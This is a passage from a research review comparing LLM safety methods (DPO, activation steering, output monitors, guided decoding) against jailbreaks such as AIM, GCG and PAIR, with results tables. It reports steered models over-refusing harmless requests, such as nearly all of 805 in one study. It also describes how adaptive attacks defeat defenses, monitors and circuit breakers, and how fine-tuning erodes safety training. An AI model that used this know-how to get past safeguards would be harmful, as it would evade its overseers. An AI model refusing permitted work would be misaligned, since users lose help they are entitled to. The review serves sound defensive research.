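| DPO | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.277 | 0.653 | 0.790 | 0.713 |
| CAA | 0.407 | 0.291 | 0.217 | 0.663 | 0.790 | 0.753 |
| Probe steering | 0.409 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 0.657 | 0.788 | 0.760 |
| Flow steering | 0.308 | 0.198 | 0.281 | 0.616 | 0.782 | 0.793 |

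DPO cut the success rate of the AIM jailbreak to about a fifteenth. Flow steering reduced it by a quarter, and the other two steering methods made no real difference.

The averages give a misleading picture of the side effects. DPO's extra over-refusal came mostly from the smallest model, which refused 0.476 of the safe prompts before any treatment and 0.692 after DPO. On the 14B model the rate rose only from 0.032 to 0.052, and on Llama it fell slightly. Flow steering's loss on MMLU came entirely from the smallest model, whose score dropped from 0.576 to 0.432. DPO's lower HumanEval score may be noise. The scores for individual models are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 problems per model, so the whole drop would be five problems out of 150.

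CAA and probe steering scored so close to the untreated models that the steering was probably too weak. Guan and colleagues scaled both vectors to length 1 and added them at strength 1. They later tried strengths up to 4, with mixed results. On the smallest model, CAA lowered attack success from 0.606 to 0.514 at best. On Llama, at one layer, it raised attack success from 0.388 to 0.618 and lowered over-refusal from 0.115 to 0.020, so the vector apparently made the model less likely to refuse. Safe answers aren't always refusals, so the difference between safe and unsafe answers may contain little of what makes a model refuse.

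### Data quality and quantity

Guan and colleagues also varied the training data for the smallest model. The original collection has 63,094 pairs, and the filtered version keeps only the 5,406 in which one answer is safe and the other unsafe. The table gives the success rate of refusal suppression, which was 0.349 without treatment.

| Training pairs | DPO, original data | DPO, filtered data | Flow steering, filtered data |
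|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.346 | 0.339 | 0.318 |
| 200 | 0.347 | 0.335 | 0.274 |
| 500 | 0.333 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | 0.314 | 0.240 | 0.263 |
| 2,000 | 0.263 | 0.128 | 0.269 |
| 5,000 (original) or 5,406 (filtered) | 0.250 | 0.003 | 0.256 |
| 63,094 | 0.099 | – | – |

DPO worked far better with 5,406 good pairs than with the entire original collection. Flow steering got most of its improvement from the first 200 good pairs and gained little from more. CAA and probe steering stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 regardless of the data used.

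Flow steering's lead with small datasets may be partly due to how little training DPO received. DPO training made two passes through the data in batches of 256, so 100 pairs produced about two weight updates. Flow steering's network made ten passes in much smaller batches. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity.

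DPO also seems to teach a fairly general habit of refusing. Training Llama on 1,500 pairs about toxicity alone lowered the success rate of refusal suppression on general harmful requests from 0.373 to 0.093, close to the 0.071 reached with general safety pairs. Training on cybercrime pairs lowered the success rate on cybercrime requests from 0.612 to 0.423, but training on pairs about physical harm lowered it further, to 0.249. This may be because the cybercrime set was only about half as large. On the 14B model, DPO with such small sets had much less effect.

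### Why the OLMo-1B result was different

On OLMo-1B, strong steering had reduced toxicity more than DPO did. The training data probably explains much of the reversal, because the OLMo-1B preference pairs were not about toxicity, whereas Guan and colleagues chose theirs for safety. In their data experiment, filtering alone lowered DPO's score from 0.250 to 0.003 with about the same number of pairs.

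The starting models also differed. OLMo-1B was a base model without refusal training, while Guan and colleagues used finished chat models, which may be harder to steer. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested honesty steering at successive training stages of OLMo-3, a later model family. In the branch that produces the ordinary chat model, the steering score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.3 at the end of training. This is weak evidence that finished chat models are harder to steer, because all the effects were small, and the most steerable version scored only 6.4.

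The two behaviors may also respond differently to a weak intervention. Toxicity is partly a matter of tone, so a slight shift at every word can make a text milder. But a slight shift toward refusing a dangerous request may not be enough to stop the model from answering. The OLMo-1B experiment also used much stronger steering.

### What benign fine-tuning undoes

Guan and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca-Cleaned and repeated the tests. They didn't repeat DPO, and they applied the old steering vectors to the updated models. The table shows AIM's success rate before and after this benign fine-tuning.

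| Model | Untreated | DPO | Flow steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.833 → 0.849 | 0.013 → 0.410 | 0.652 → 0.780 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.166 → 0.393 | 0.000 → 0.029 | 0.153 → 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.233 → 0.962 | 0.067 → 0.869 | 0.118 → 0.927 |
| Average | 0.411 → 0.735 | 0.027 → 0.436 | 0.308 → 0.602 |

The success rate of AIM attacks on the DPO models rose from 0.027 to 0.436 after the fine-tuning, but the untreated models also became much easier to attack. Before the fine-tuning, DPO prevented 93% of the AIM attacks that succeeded against the untreated models, and afterward it prevented 41%. It did better against refusal suppression, which had a success rate of 0.149, compared with 0.394 for the untreated models.

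The amount of protection that survived varied greatly between models. Llama kept nearly all of it, while on the 14B model the AIM jailbreak succeeded almost as often with DPO as without it. The average may therefore not represent a typical loss.

These results aren't good evidence that flow steering lasts longer than DPO under further fine-tuning. AIM's success rate rose less against flow steering than against DPO, but refusal suppression's rose slightly more. On Llama, flow steering even improved after the fine-tuning, but moving it from layer 16 to layer 8 raised AIM's success rate from 0.077 to 0.712. Layer 8 had looked like the better choice before the fine-tuning.

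Writing the steering into the weights doesn't solve this problem. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that routine fine-tuning can undo much of such an edit's effect on behavior while leaving the edit itself almost intact. The new training bypasses the edit, and how much of the effect is lost depends on how strongly that training opposes the steered behavior. Developers therefore need to test the behavior again after fine-tuning, because they learn little about safety from checking that the edit is still in the weights.

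### Blocking answers after the model has written them

Guan and colleagues did not test guided decoding; their closest method was a monitor that checks finished answers. It passes the request and answer through a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a linear probe scores the activation at each token. If the average score over any 16-token window exceeds a threshold, the monitor replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

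On the 14B DPO model after benign fine-tuning, blocking (replacing flagged answers with a refusal) lowered the average success of the two jailbreaks from 0.500 to 0.042, slightly below the 0.058 for DPO alone before the fine-tuning. Over-refusal rose only from 0.108 to 0.124. Asking the model to rewrite flagged answers worked equally well. With flow steering, blocking reduced attack success from 0.639 to 0.056.

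A classifier that reads text can provide the same benefit as a probe that reads activations. In a separate test on a 1.5B DPO model, the probe and Qwen3Guard, a text-based safety classifier, each lowered AIM's success rate from 0.185 to 0.022. A probe needs roughly 760,000 times less additional computation than Qwen3Guard when it reads the activations of the model writing the answer. It didn't have this advantage in the blocking experiments, because a second model had to process every answer.

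Guided decoding requires judging unfinished text, which is harder than judging complete answers, so a good score on finished text is a poor reason to trust a classifier as a discriminator during generation. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model to classify complete answers, and it separated harmful from safe ones almost perfectly. On answers still being generated, it caught only 57.5% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and wrongly flagged 5.8%, and it typically raised its first alarm within the first 4% of the answer.

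The jailbreaks in all these tests were fixed in advance, so the results don't cover adaptive attacks, including prompts written to get past the monitor. Several control experiments used a single training run, so small differences between methods are uncertain. The gap between DPO and the steering methods before benign fine-tuning is large and consistent enough across the three models that this uncertainty doesn't matter much.

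### A prompt can outperform steering

Prompting the model is a simpler alternative to steering and fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. The comparison used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each.

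A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any rating made the whole score zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA fine-tuning 0.615, steering with a difference-of-means vector 0.239 and steering with a probe's direction 0.098. As the steering got stronger, the answers followed the instructions less well.

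The same two directions detected concepts very well, scoring 0.942 and 0.940 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. As in the experiments with ITI, good detection did not lead to good steering. Training a direction can improve steering but doesn't always. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains a direction for detection and steering together and scored 0.543 on steering, while another trained vector scored only 0.026.

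Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features that can each serve as a steering direction, also scored poorly on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this result. They found that the features come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels them, though the features would still be well behind prompting.

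A safety instruction is part of the text the model reads, and a jailbreak can contradict it. In *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), prompting was much worse than steering at producing refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a system prompt asking for safe answers lowered attack success only from 4.59% to 4.46%, while adding a refusal direction at every token position lowered it to zero. Attack success doesn't measure over-refusal, though, and the steered model refused about 97% of 805 harmless requests, including one about how to clean a showerhead. The two Llama models refused all 805 when steered this way.

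### How much ability safety training costs

Li and colleagues compared their SafeSteer method with five other ways of training a model for safety. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate on seven safety benchmarks, then the average score on five tests of general ability, both as percentages.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87 / 71.68 | 4.59 / 68.90 | 5.26 / 63.61 | 3.75 / 63.64 |
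| DPO-Mix | 1.70 / 67.10 | 8.89 / 61.44 | 4.42 / 61.62 | 15.76 / 61.20 |
| MoCAN | 1.13 / 69.35 | 4.92 / 68.44 | 2.74 / 57.79 | 3.64 / 62.65 |
| W-DOOR | 2.78 / 48.00 | 8.93 / 54.21 | 3.50 / 34.04 | 3.67 / 37.82 |
| BFPO | 1.14 / 71.49 | 3.75 / 69.48 | 5.34 / 63.07 | 2.49 / 63.02 |
| NSPO | 1.18 / 71.42 | 4.68 / 68.86 | 5.35 / 63.21 | 3.75 / 63.08 |
| SafeSteer | 0.91 / 71.39 | 1.48 / 69.17 | 4.06 / 62.86 | 3.54 / 63.18 |

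W-DOOR cut the general score of Llama-3.2-3B from 63.61 to 34.04. MMLU fell only from 62.19 to 55.83, but GSM8K fell from 72.78 to 3.56. A developer who tested only MMLU would have seen a moderate loss and missed that the model could hardly solve arithmetic problems any more. BFPO, a preference-training method, never lowered the average score by more than 0.62 points, so safety training doesn't have to cause such losses.

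DPO-Mix, which trains on equal shares of safety and helpfulness preferences, made two of the models easier to attack. Guan and colleagues found the opposite for DPO, but they used only pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the choice of pairs is again a likely explanation. The loss of ability also differed, as DPO-Mix raised Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score but lowered its instruction-following score from 95.96 to 59.13.

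The untreated models answered few of these harmful requests to begin with, so differences of less than a percentage point between methods mean little.

### Steering models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their working before the final answer, and the working can contain harmful details even if the answer is a refusal. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, tried to steer both the working and the answer in three open models. They defined 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm, and for each one computed a direction from unsafe to safe activations. A gate applies a direction only if the prompt's activation is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one.

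The best compromise between safety and accuracy was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On about 2,000 held-out prompts, cases of unsafe reasoning fell from 354 to 197 and unsafe answers fell from 360 to 203, which is still about one prompt in ten. The model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Safer reasoning didn't always lead to equally safe answers. On MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, unsafe reasoning fell by 77%, from 237 cases to 54, but unsafe answers fell by only 24%, and the loss of general ability was larger. On the smallest model, gated steering cut the unsafe rate by 0.45, but applying all 20 directions to every prompt cut it by only 0.05. Raising the steering strength from 2.0 to 2.5 made the results worse, possibly because large pushes move activations out of their normal range.

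### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

General ability tests can miss damage to how a model handles harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because they don't include such requests. To test for this damage, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 similar but harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts keep the structure of the harmful request, and the other half reuse its alarming words in an innocent context.

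The four steering methods tested were AST, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt, while CAST adds one only when the prompt meets a condition. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to how harmful the prompt appears, and AlphaSteer learns a correction intended to leave ordinary prompts alone. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused, followed by the percentage of similar but harmless requests that it did not refuse.

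| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

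With CAST, Llama refused 29% of the harmless neighbors, up from 3%, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points. The gate probably stays closed for exam questions and opens for anything that resembles the original harmful prompt. With AlphaSteer, Mistral answered nearly all the harmless neighbors but lost 10.3 points on MMLU, so neither test can replace the other.

AlphaSteer's mistakes on Llama were mostly refusals of prompts with the same structure as a harmful one, while CAST's mistakes on Gemma came more often from reacting to individual words. A longer list of words to ignore would help with CAST's mistakes but not with AlphaSteer's.

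The untreated models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful requests, even though these were close variants of prompts that had worked on them. A small change of wording can often turn a successful attack into a refusal, and presumably the reverse. Canesse and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so DPO might have the same trouble with harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

### Steering as part of training

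Steering can also be used only during training, as in SafeSteer. The steered model, which refuses nearly everything, serves as the teacher. SafeSteer finds the 50 tokens whose probability the steering raises most consistently, including "illegal" and "harmful". The original model then writes answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities for those 50 tokens toward the teacher's.

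The trained model gains some of the teacher's caution without refusing everything, as the teacher tends to do. It refused between 1.2% and 4.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% for the untreated models. Restricting the training to 50 tokens, rather than the whole vocabulary, helps preserve ability. On Llama-3.2-3B, training on the whole vocabulary lowered the average score for mathematics and programming from 44.92 to 41.05. The method requires a model that can already refuse requests, so it wouldn't work on a base model.

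Anthropic's persona vectors can be used to steer a model while it runs or during fine-tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a description of a character trait and computes the difference between average activations with and without that trait. Subtracting this vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning. In the version in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), researchers add the vector at one layer and every token position, then remove it before deployment.

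Adding a steering vector for the unwanted trait during training could keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose an activation's coordinate for the trait is 1, and the new training data would raise it to 3. If the vector adds the missing 2 during training, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the coordinate returns to 1 when the vector is removed. Without the vector, training would build the shift into the weights, and someone would have to subtract 2 from the activations every time the model ran.

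Preventative steering leaves nothing for a user to switch off, and it avoids the side effects of steering every answer. But it only keeps new training from adding a trait, so it can't remove one the model already has. It could also block a skill the developers want to teach if that skill lies partly along the same direction as the trait.

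## Tests with stronger attacks and unfamiliar prompts

Guan and colleagues chose their two jailbreaks in advance, as many researchers do. A success rate on a fixed list is an average over prompts written earlier, often to attack other models. An attacker needs only one prompt that gets past the defense, and can keep changing it until it does. A defense can therefore stop every prompt on the list and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defense.

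### What a fair test requires

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defenses. The 12 included safety prompts, fine-tuned models and classifiers that screen text, but no guided decoding or run-time steering. Some of the defenses aim to stop jailbreaks, and others aim to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads.

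According to Nasr and colleagues, much of the problem is that developers train or tune a defense on known attacks and then test it on similar ones, so it may learn little beyond what those examples look like. Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attack reached 96%.

The attacker should know how the defense works and have plenty of computing power, since a defense that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster offers little security. By this standard, running a well-known attack program unchanged with little computing power isn't an adaptive test. Researchers should also state how much of the model the attacker can see.

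People should attack the defense too. More than 500 people joined a competition that Nasr and colleagues organized. On a selection of the tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares one program with many people, but real defenses also face many attackers. Even if every participant fails, a better attacker may still succeed.

### Judges and repeated attempts

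Attack success rates also depend on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and graded the results with three automatic judges. The average success rate was 68.3% with a search for refusal phrases, 20.0% with a fine-tuned classifier, and 26.8% with a language model following the StrongREJECT grading instructions.

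The judges' results differed most for an attack that uses less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase search and 2.7% according to the StrongREJECT grader. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. Strictness alone doesn't explain the differences between judges, because the classifier gave a higher success rate than the StrongREJECT grader for this attack (62.7% versus 2.7%) but a lower one for an attack based on fictional stories (0% versus 37.3%).

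*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. The best was JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers, and the StrongREJECT grader matched them on 89.5%. JADES's developers had assembled these answers, but JADES also came first on another group's collection.

A judge can get the overall rate roughly right while misjudging many individual answers. The second collection had 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people counted 73 as successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test suite, counted about 85, but people had counted only about 55 of those. *MT-JailBench* (2026) tested attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, where partial answers make judging harder. Success rates fell when three judges had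 to agree, and they fell most for attacks whose developers had used permissive judges.

The number of attempts also matters. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the same 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of the three judges found a harmful answer. With 100 answers per request at an ordinary temperature, the StrongREJECT grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. We would expect this from a model that has learned to give harmful answers only rarely.

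But more attempts create more chances for the judge to make an error. On the first collection, even JADES misclassified 5.8% of the failed answers as successes. If its errors were independent, 25 failed attempts would produce at least one false success 78% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which makes their high rates more believable.

Sampling settings can hide a weakness too. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a search for harmful answers that Llama 3.1 could give to 128 prompts. For 30 of the prompts, the search found none at the default settings but found some after a slight change to them. Guided decoding also changes the token probabilities, so a test at one temperature is weak evidence of how it would behave at another.

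### Steering that loosens refusals

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried five steering methods on four chat models to reduce over-refusal without making the models more willing to help with harmful requests.

One of the five methods uses a difference of means, as CAA does, and another uses a probe's direction, as ITI does. The supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1 both train the vector. The fifth method, partial orthogonalization, starts from a direction for mistaken refusals, removes some of its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and projects the result out of the activations.

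Goyal and Daumé tried to preserve justified refusals. For the first four methods, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples the vector should steer the model toward. They also chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between how often the model answered harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. Then they combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 known jailbreaks to make 2,500 test prompts.

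Each cell in the table gives the score before steering and the range across the five methods afterward. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, and higher is safer.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on direct harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.88–0.94 | 0.97 → 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 → 0.25–0.36 |
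| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.88–0.94 | 0.88 → 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 → 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 0.84–1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 → 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.72–0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44–0.50 |

Safety on direct requests was mostly preserved, with some losses on the two Llama models. Safety under jailbreaks fell for every method on every model. General ability and fluency changed little, except with the supervised steering vector on Qwen, which lowered the MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33 and raised perplexity from about 4 to 16. That combination also had the smallest loss of jailbreak safety, from 0.60 to 0.55, perhaps because the damaged model's answers were less usable in general.

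Methods that made a model answer more of the harmless requests generally reduced its resistance to jailbreaks by more. The protective examples didn't help much. On Llama-3.1-8B, the four methods that used them reduced jailbreak safety by 0.19 to 0.30, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 without them.

To find out why, Goyal and Daumé plotted activations at the last token of different kinds of prompt. The activations for harmful requests inside a jailbreak lay close to those for harmless requests. A vector that makes the model comply with prompts in that region will therefore also act on the jailbreak prompts.

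The earlier two-dimensional example shows how ordinary refusals can survive this. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 1.1. Subtracting 0.5 moves a harmless but alarming question from 1.5 to 1.0, so the model now answers it. A plainly harmful request moves from 3 to 2.5, and the model still refuses. But the disguised request at 1.2 moves to 0.7, so the model answers that too.

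The plot shows only two of thousands of dimensions, so the disguised requests may be easier to separate in others. The jailbreaks came from a fixed list, and an adaptive attacker might succeed even more often.

A second experiment suggests that the problem isn't limited to jailbreaks. The same five methods steered models to rely on a supplied passage rather than on what they had learned in training. Accuracy stayed mostly stable without a passage, but when the passage was irrelevant to the question, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

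These results show that a steered model can pass the usual tests of ability and refusal while becoming much easier to attack. The vectors here steered away from refusal, so the results are not evidence that steering toward refusal makes a model easier to jailbreak.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found larger side effects with vectors made only from harmless data. One vector encouraged compliance, and another encouraged answers in JSON, a structured data format. On Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, though unrelated to safety, raised that success rate from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B.

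Unlike Goyal and Daumé's vectors, these seriously weakened ordinary refusals, probably because they weren't built to preserve refusals of harmful requests. In a preliminary test, a vector made from both harmless and harmful prompts did less damage.

Xiong and colleagues also ran automated attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers. The attacker could read the answers but not see or change the steering. On Llama-2-7B, one such attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. The success rate of another, PAIR, rose from 10% to 20% with the compliance vector, a difference of only five requests out of 50.

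### Steering that adds refusals

Evidence on steering meant to block harmful answers is more encouraging, but the attacks were weaker. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested AdaSteer on Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. The number of prompts with flagged answers fell from 218 to 85. On 400 direct requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, the number rose from 17 to 22, which is probably noise.

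Both sets of prompts were fixed. The flags came from OpenAI's moderation service, which can also flag a refusal that repeats the harmful request, so these counts aren't quite attack success rates. Saglam and Kalogerias' own method, a successor to TIDE, brought both counts to zero, but like TIDE, it optimizes for the same scorer that grades its answers.

The earlier GCG test on steered OLMo-1B models used a general-purpose attack, not an adaptive one. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) recounts that attacks designed against defenses that monitor or reshape activations have usually succeeded. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers.

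### Guided decoding and rollback

SafeDecoding (2024) uses an expert model, as DExperts does, but to stop jailbreaks. It fine-tunes the expert on refusals of harmful requests and uses it to raise the probability of cautious tokens. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes similar later methods that score tokens or partial answers with expert or reward models to defend against attacks such as GCG and PAIR.

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a test of SafeDecoding on Llama-3.1-8B with nine attacks. Three never succeeded, the most successful worked 44% of the time, and the average success rate was 17.6%. The average depends heavily on which attacks the testers include, and an attacker would use the best one. The same nine attacks were used against a range of defenses, so the test was broad but not adaptive. SafeDecoding had few side effects in a separate test. Over-refusal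 was 6.4%, compared with 8.0% without a defense, and accuracy was almost unchanged.

In RAIN, the model evaluates its own text and rewinds when it finds the text harmful. Derya and Sunar argue that both SafeDecoding and RAIN rely on the model's own safety signals, which jailbreaks are designed to suppress. This seems more convincing for RAIN, since a prompt that gets the model to write harmful text may also keep it from judging that text harmful. SafeDecoding uses a separate expert model, although the expert receives the same prompt.

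With CARE, the other rollback method, an attacker would also have to get past the separate guard model, but we can't tell from the earlier results how well the guard would resist deliberate attempts to evade it.

Nasr and colleagues' attacks on stand-alone classifiers give some idea of how guided decoding might hold up against an adaptive attacker. Their automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers and 71% of the time against the other. The attacker could see each classifier's confidence score, which a provider would normally keep private. The classifiers also looked for injected instructions, which the attacker writes directly. A discriminator that reads the model's answer may be harder to fool, because the attacker controls that text only through the prompt. Until someone tests a particular decoder with adaptive attacks, its results on fixed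 attacks are best read as an upper limit on its security.

### Fine-tuning

Deliberative alignment is a newer kind of safety training in which developers fine-tune a model on a strong model's answers and the reasoning about safety rules that it wrote before each answer. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested two small models against the PAIR attack before and after this training. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% on Llama 3.2 1B.

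The two models learned from different teachers and differ in size, so it isn't clear why one gained so much more. In other runs, a larger teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. However, Qwen 2.5 14B lost about half of its general ability after learning from a very small teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

Pathmanathan and Huang call PAIR an adaptive attack because it responds to the model's answers. But it wasn't designed to defeat deliberative alignment, so it doesn't meet Nasr and colleagues' standard. An attacker who studied how these models reason about the rules might do better than 18%.

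Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to answer safely while the trainer disturbs its activations, also did well in a demanding test. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* searched for harmful answers from a model trained this way and found none at the default sampling settings. With different settings, it found them for only 2.34% of prompts. The search looks for harmful answers to given prompts, so it is better at testing whether a model will produce one by chance than whether new jailbreaks will work.

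Pathmanathan and Huang also tried to improve their trained models at the decoding stage. They noticed that unsafe answers produced activations closer to those of the original model, so they generated eight answers to each prompt and kept the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. This lowered attack success on three fixed benchmarks by an average of 28% to 35% across many combinations of teacher and student. It made almost no difference against PAIR, where the success rate stayed at 18% on Qwen and went from 68% to 66% on Llama.

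## What researchers find inside models after detoxification

The activations behind the unsafe answers that Pathmanathan and Huang studied suggest that safety training leaves much of the original model in place. Other researchers have checked this more directly by locating the parts of a model that produce toxic text and measuring how much training changes them.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2 before and after DPO

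The claim that DPO bypasses a model's toxic abilities without deleting them goes back to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 Medium, concentrating on the small network in each layer. Its output is a sum over thousands of units, or neurons:

output = Σ σ(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

Here h is the incoming activation. The key vector kᵢ determines when neuron i responds, and the neuron then adds the value vector vᵢ to the activations. The function σ is close to zero for negative inputs and passes large positive ones through almost unchanged.

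To find the toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction and converted them into logits to see which tokens they promoted. Many promoted swearwords, while one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors affect the output.

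Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations, using PPLM to generate the toxic ones. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The weights hardly changed, with each set having a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, and the toxic value vectors stayed practically the same.

Detoxification changed how strongly the toxic neurons responded. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. If k · h is 0.5 on some prompt and the offset lowers it by 0.6 to −0.1, the neuron adds almost nothing.

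Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so the high similarity is weak evidence by itself. Lee and colleagues found better evidence by reversing the effect. When they made just seven toxic neurons respond more strongly, toxicity rose back to 0.458, about the untreated level, with no loss of fluency. They suggested that a more robust method might eliminate the toxic regions, which is the aim of *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026).

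### A change spread over half the neurons

Amplifying seven neurons was enough to make the model toxic again, but DPO may have reduced toxicity mainly by means other than suppressing those seven. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* using activation patching, in which they ran the original model with chosen neurons held at their average values from the DPO model. If those neurons explained DPO's effect, toxicity should fall about as much as it does with DPO.

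The table gives average toxicity on 1,199 difficult prompts, scored by Detoxify.

| Treatment | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching all neurons that moved away from toxicity | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
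| Steering with the probe's direction | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Small edits to 55% of neurons | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 2.5% in Gemma. DPO changed activations throughout the model. After training, between 52% and 58% of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more.

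Yang and colleagues sort the neurons whose changes reduce toxicity into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups brought toxicity close to DPO's level or below it. Together, the groups contain every neuron that moved in the direction that reduces toxicity, which is more than half of all neurons, so this explanation is less specific than it may sound.

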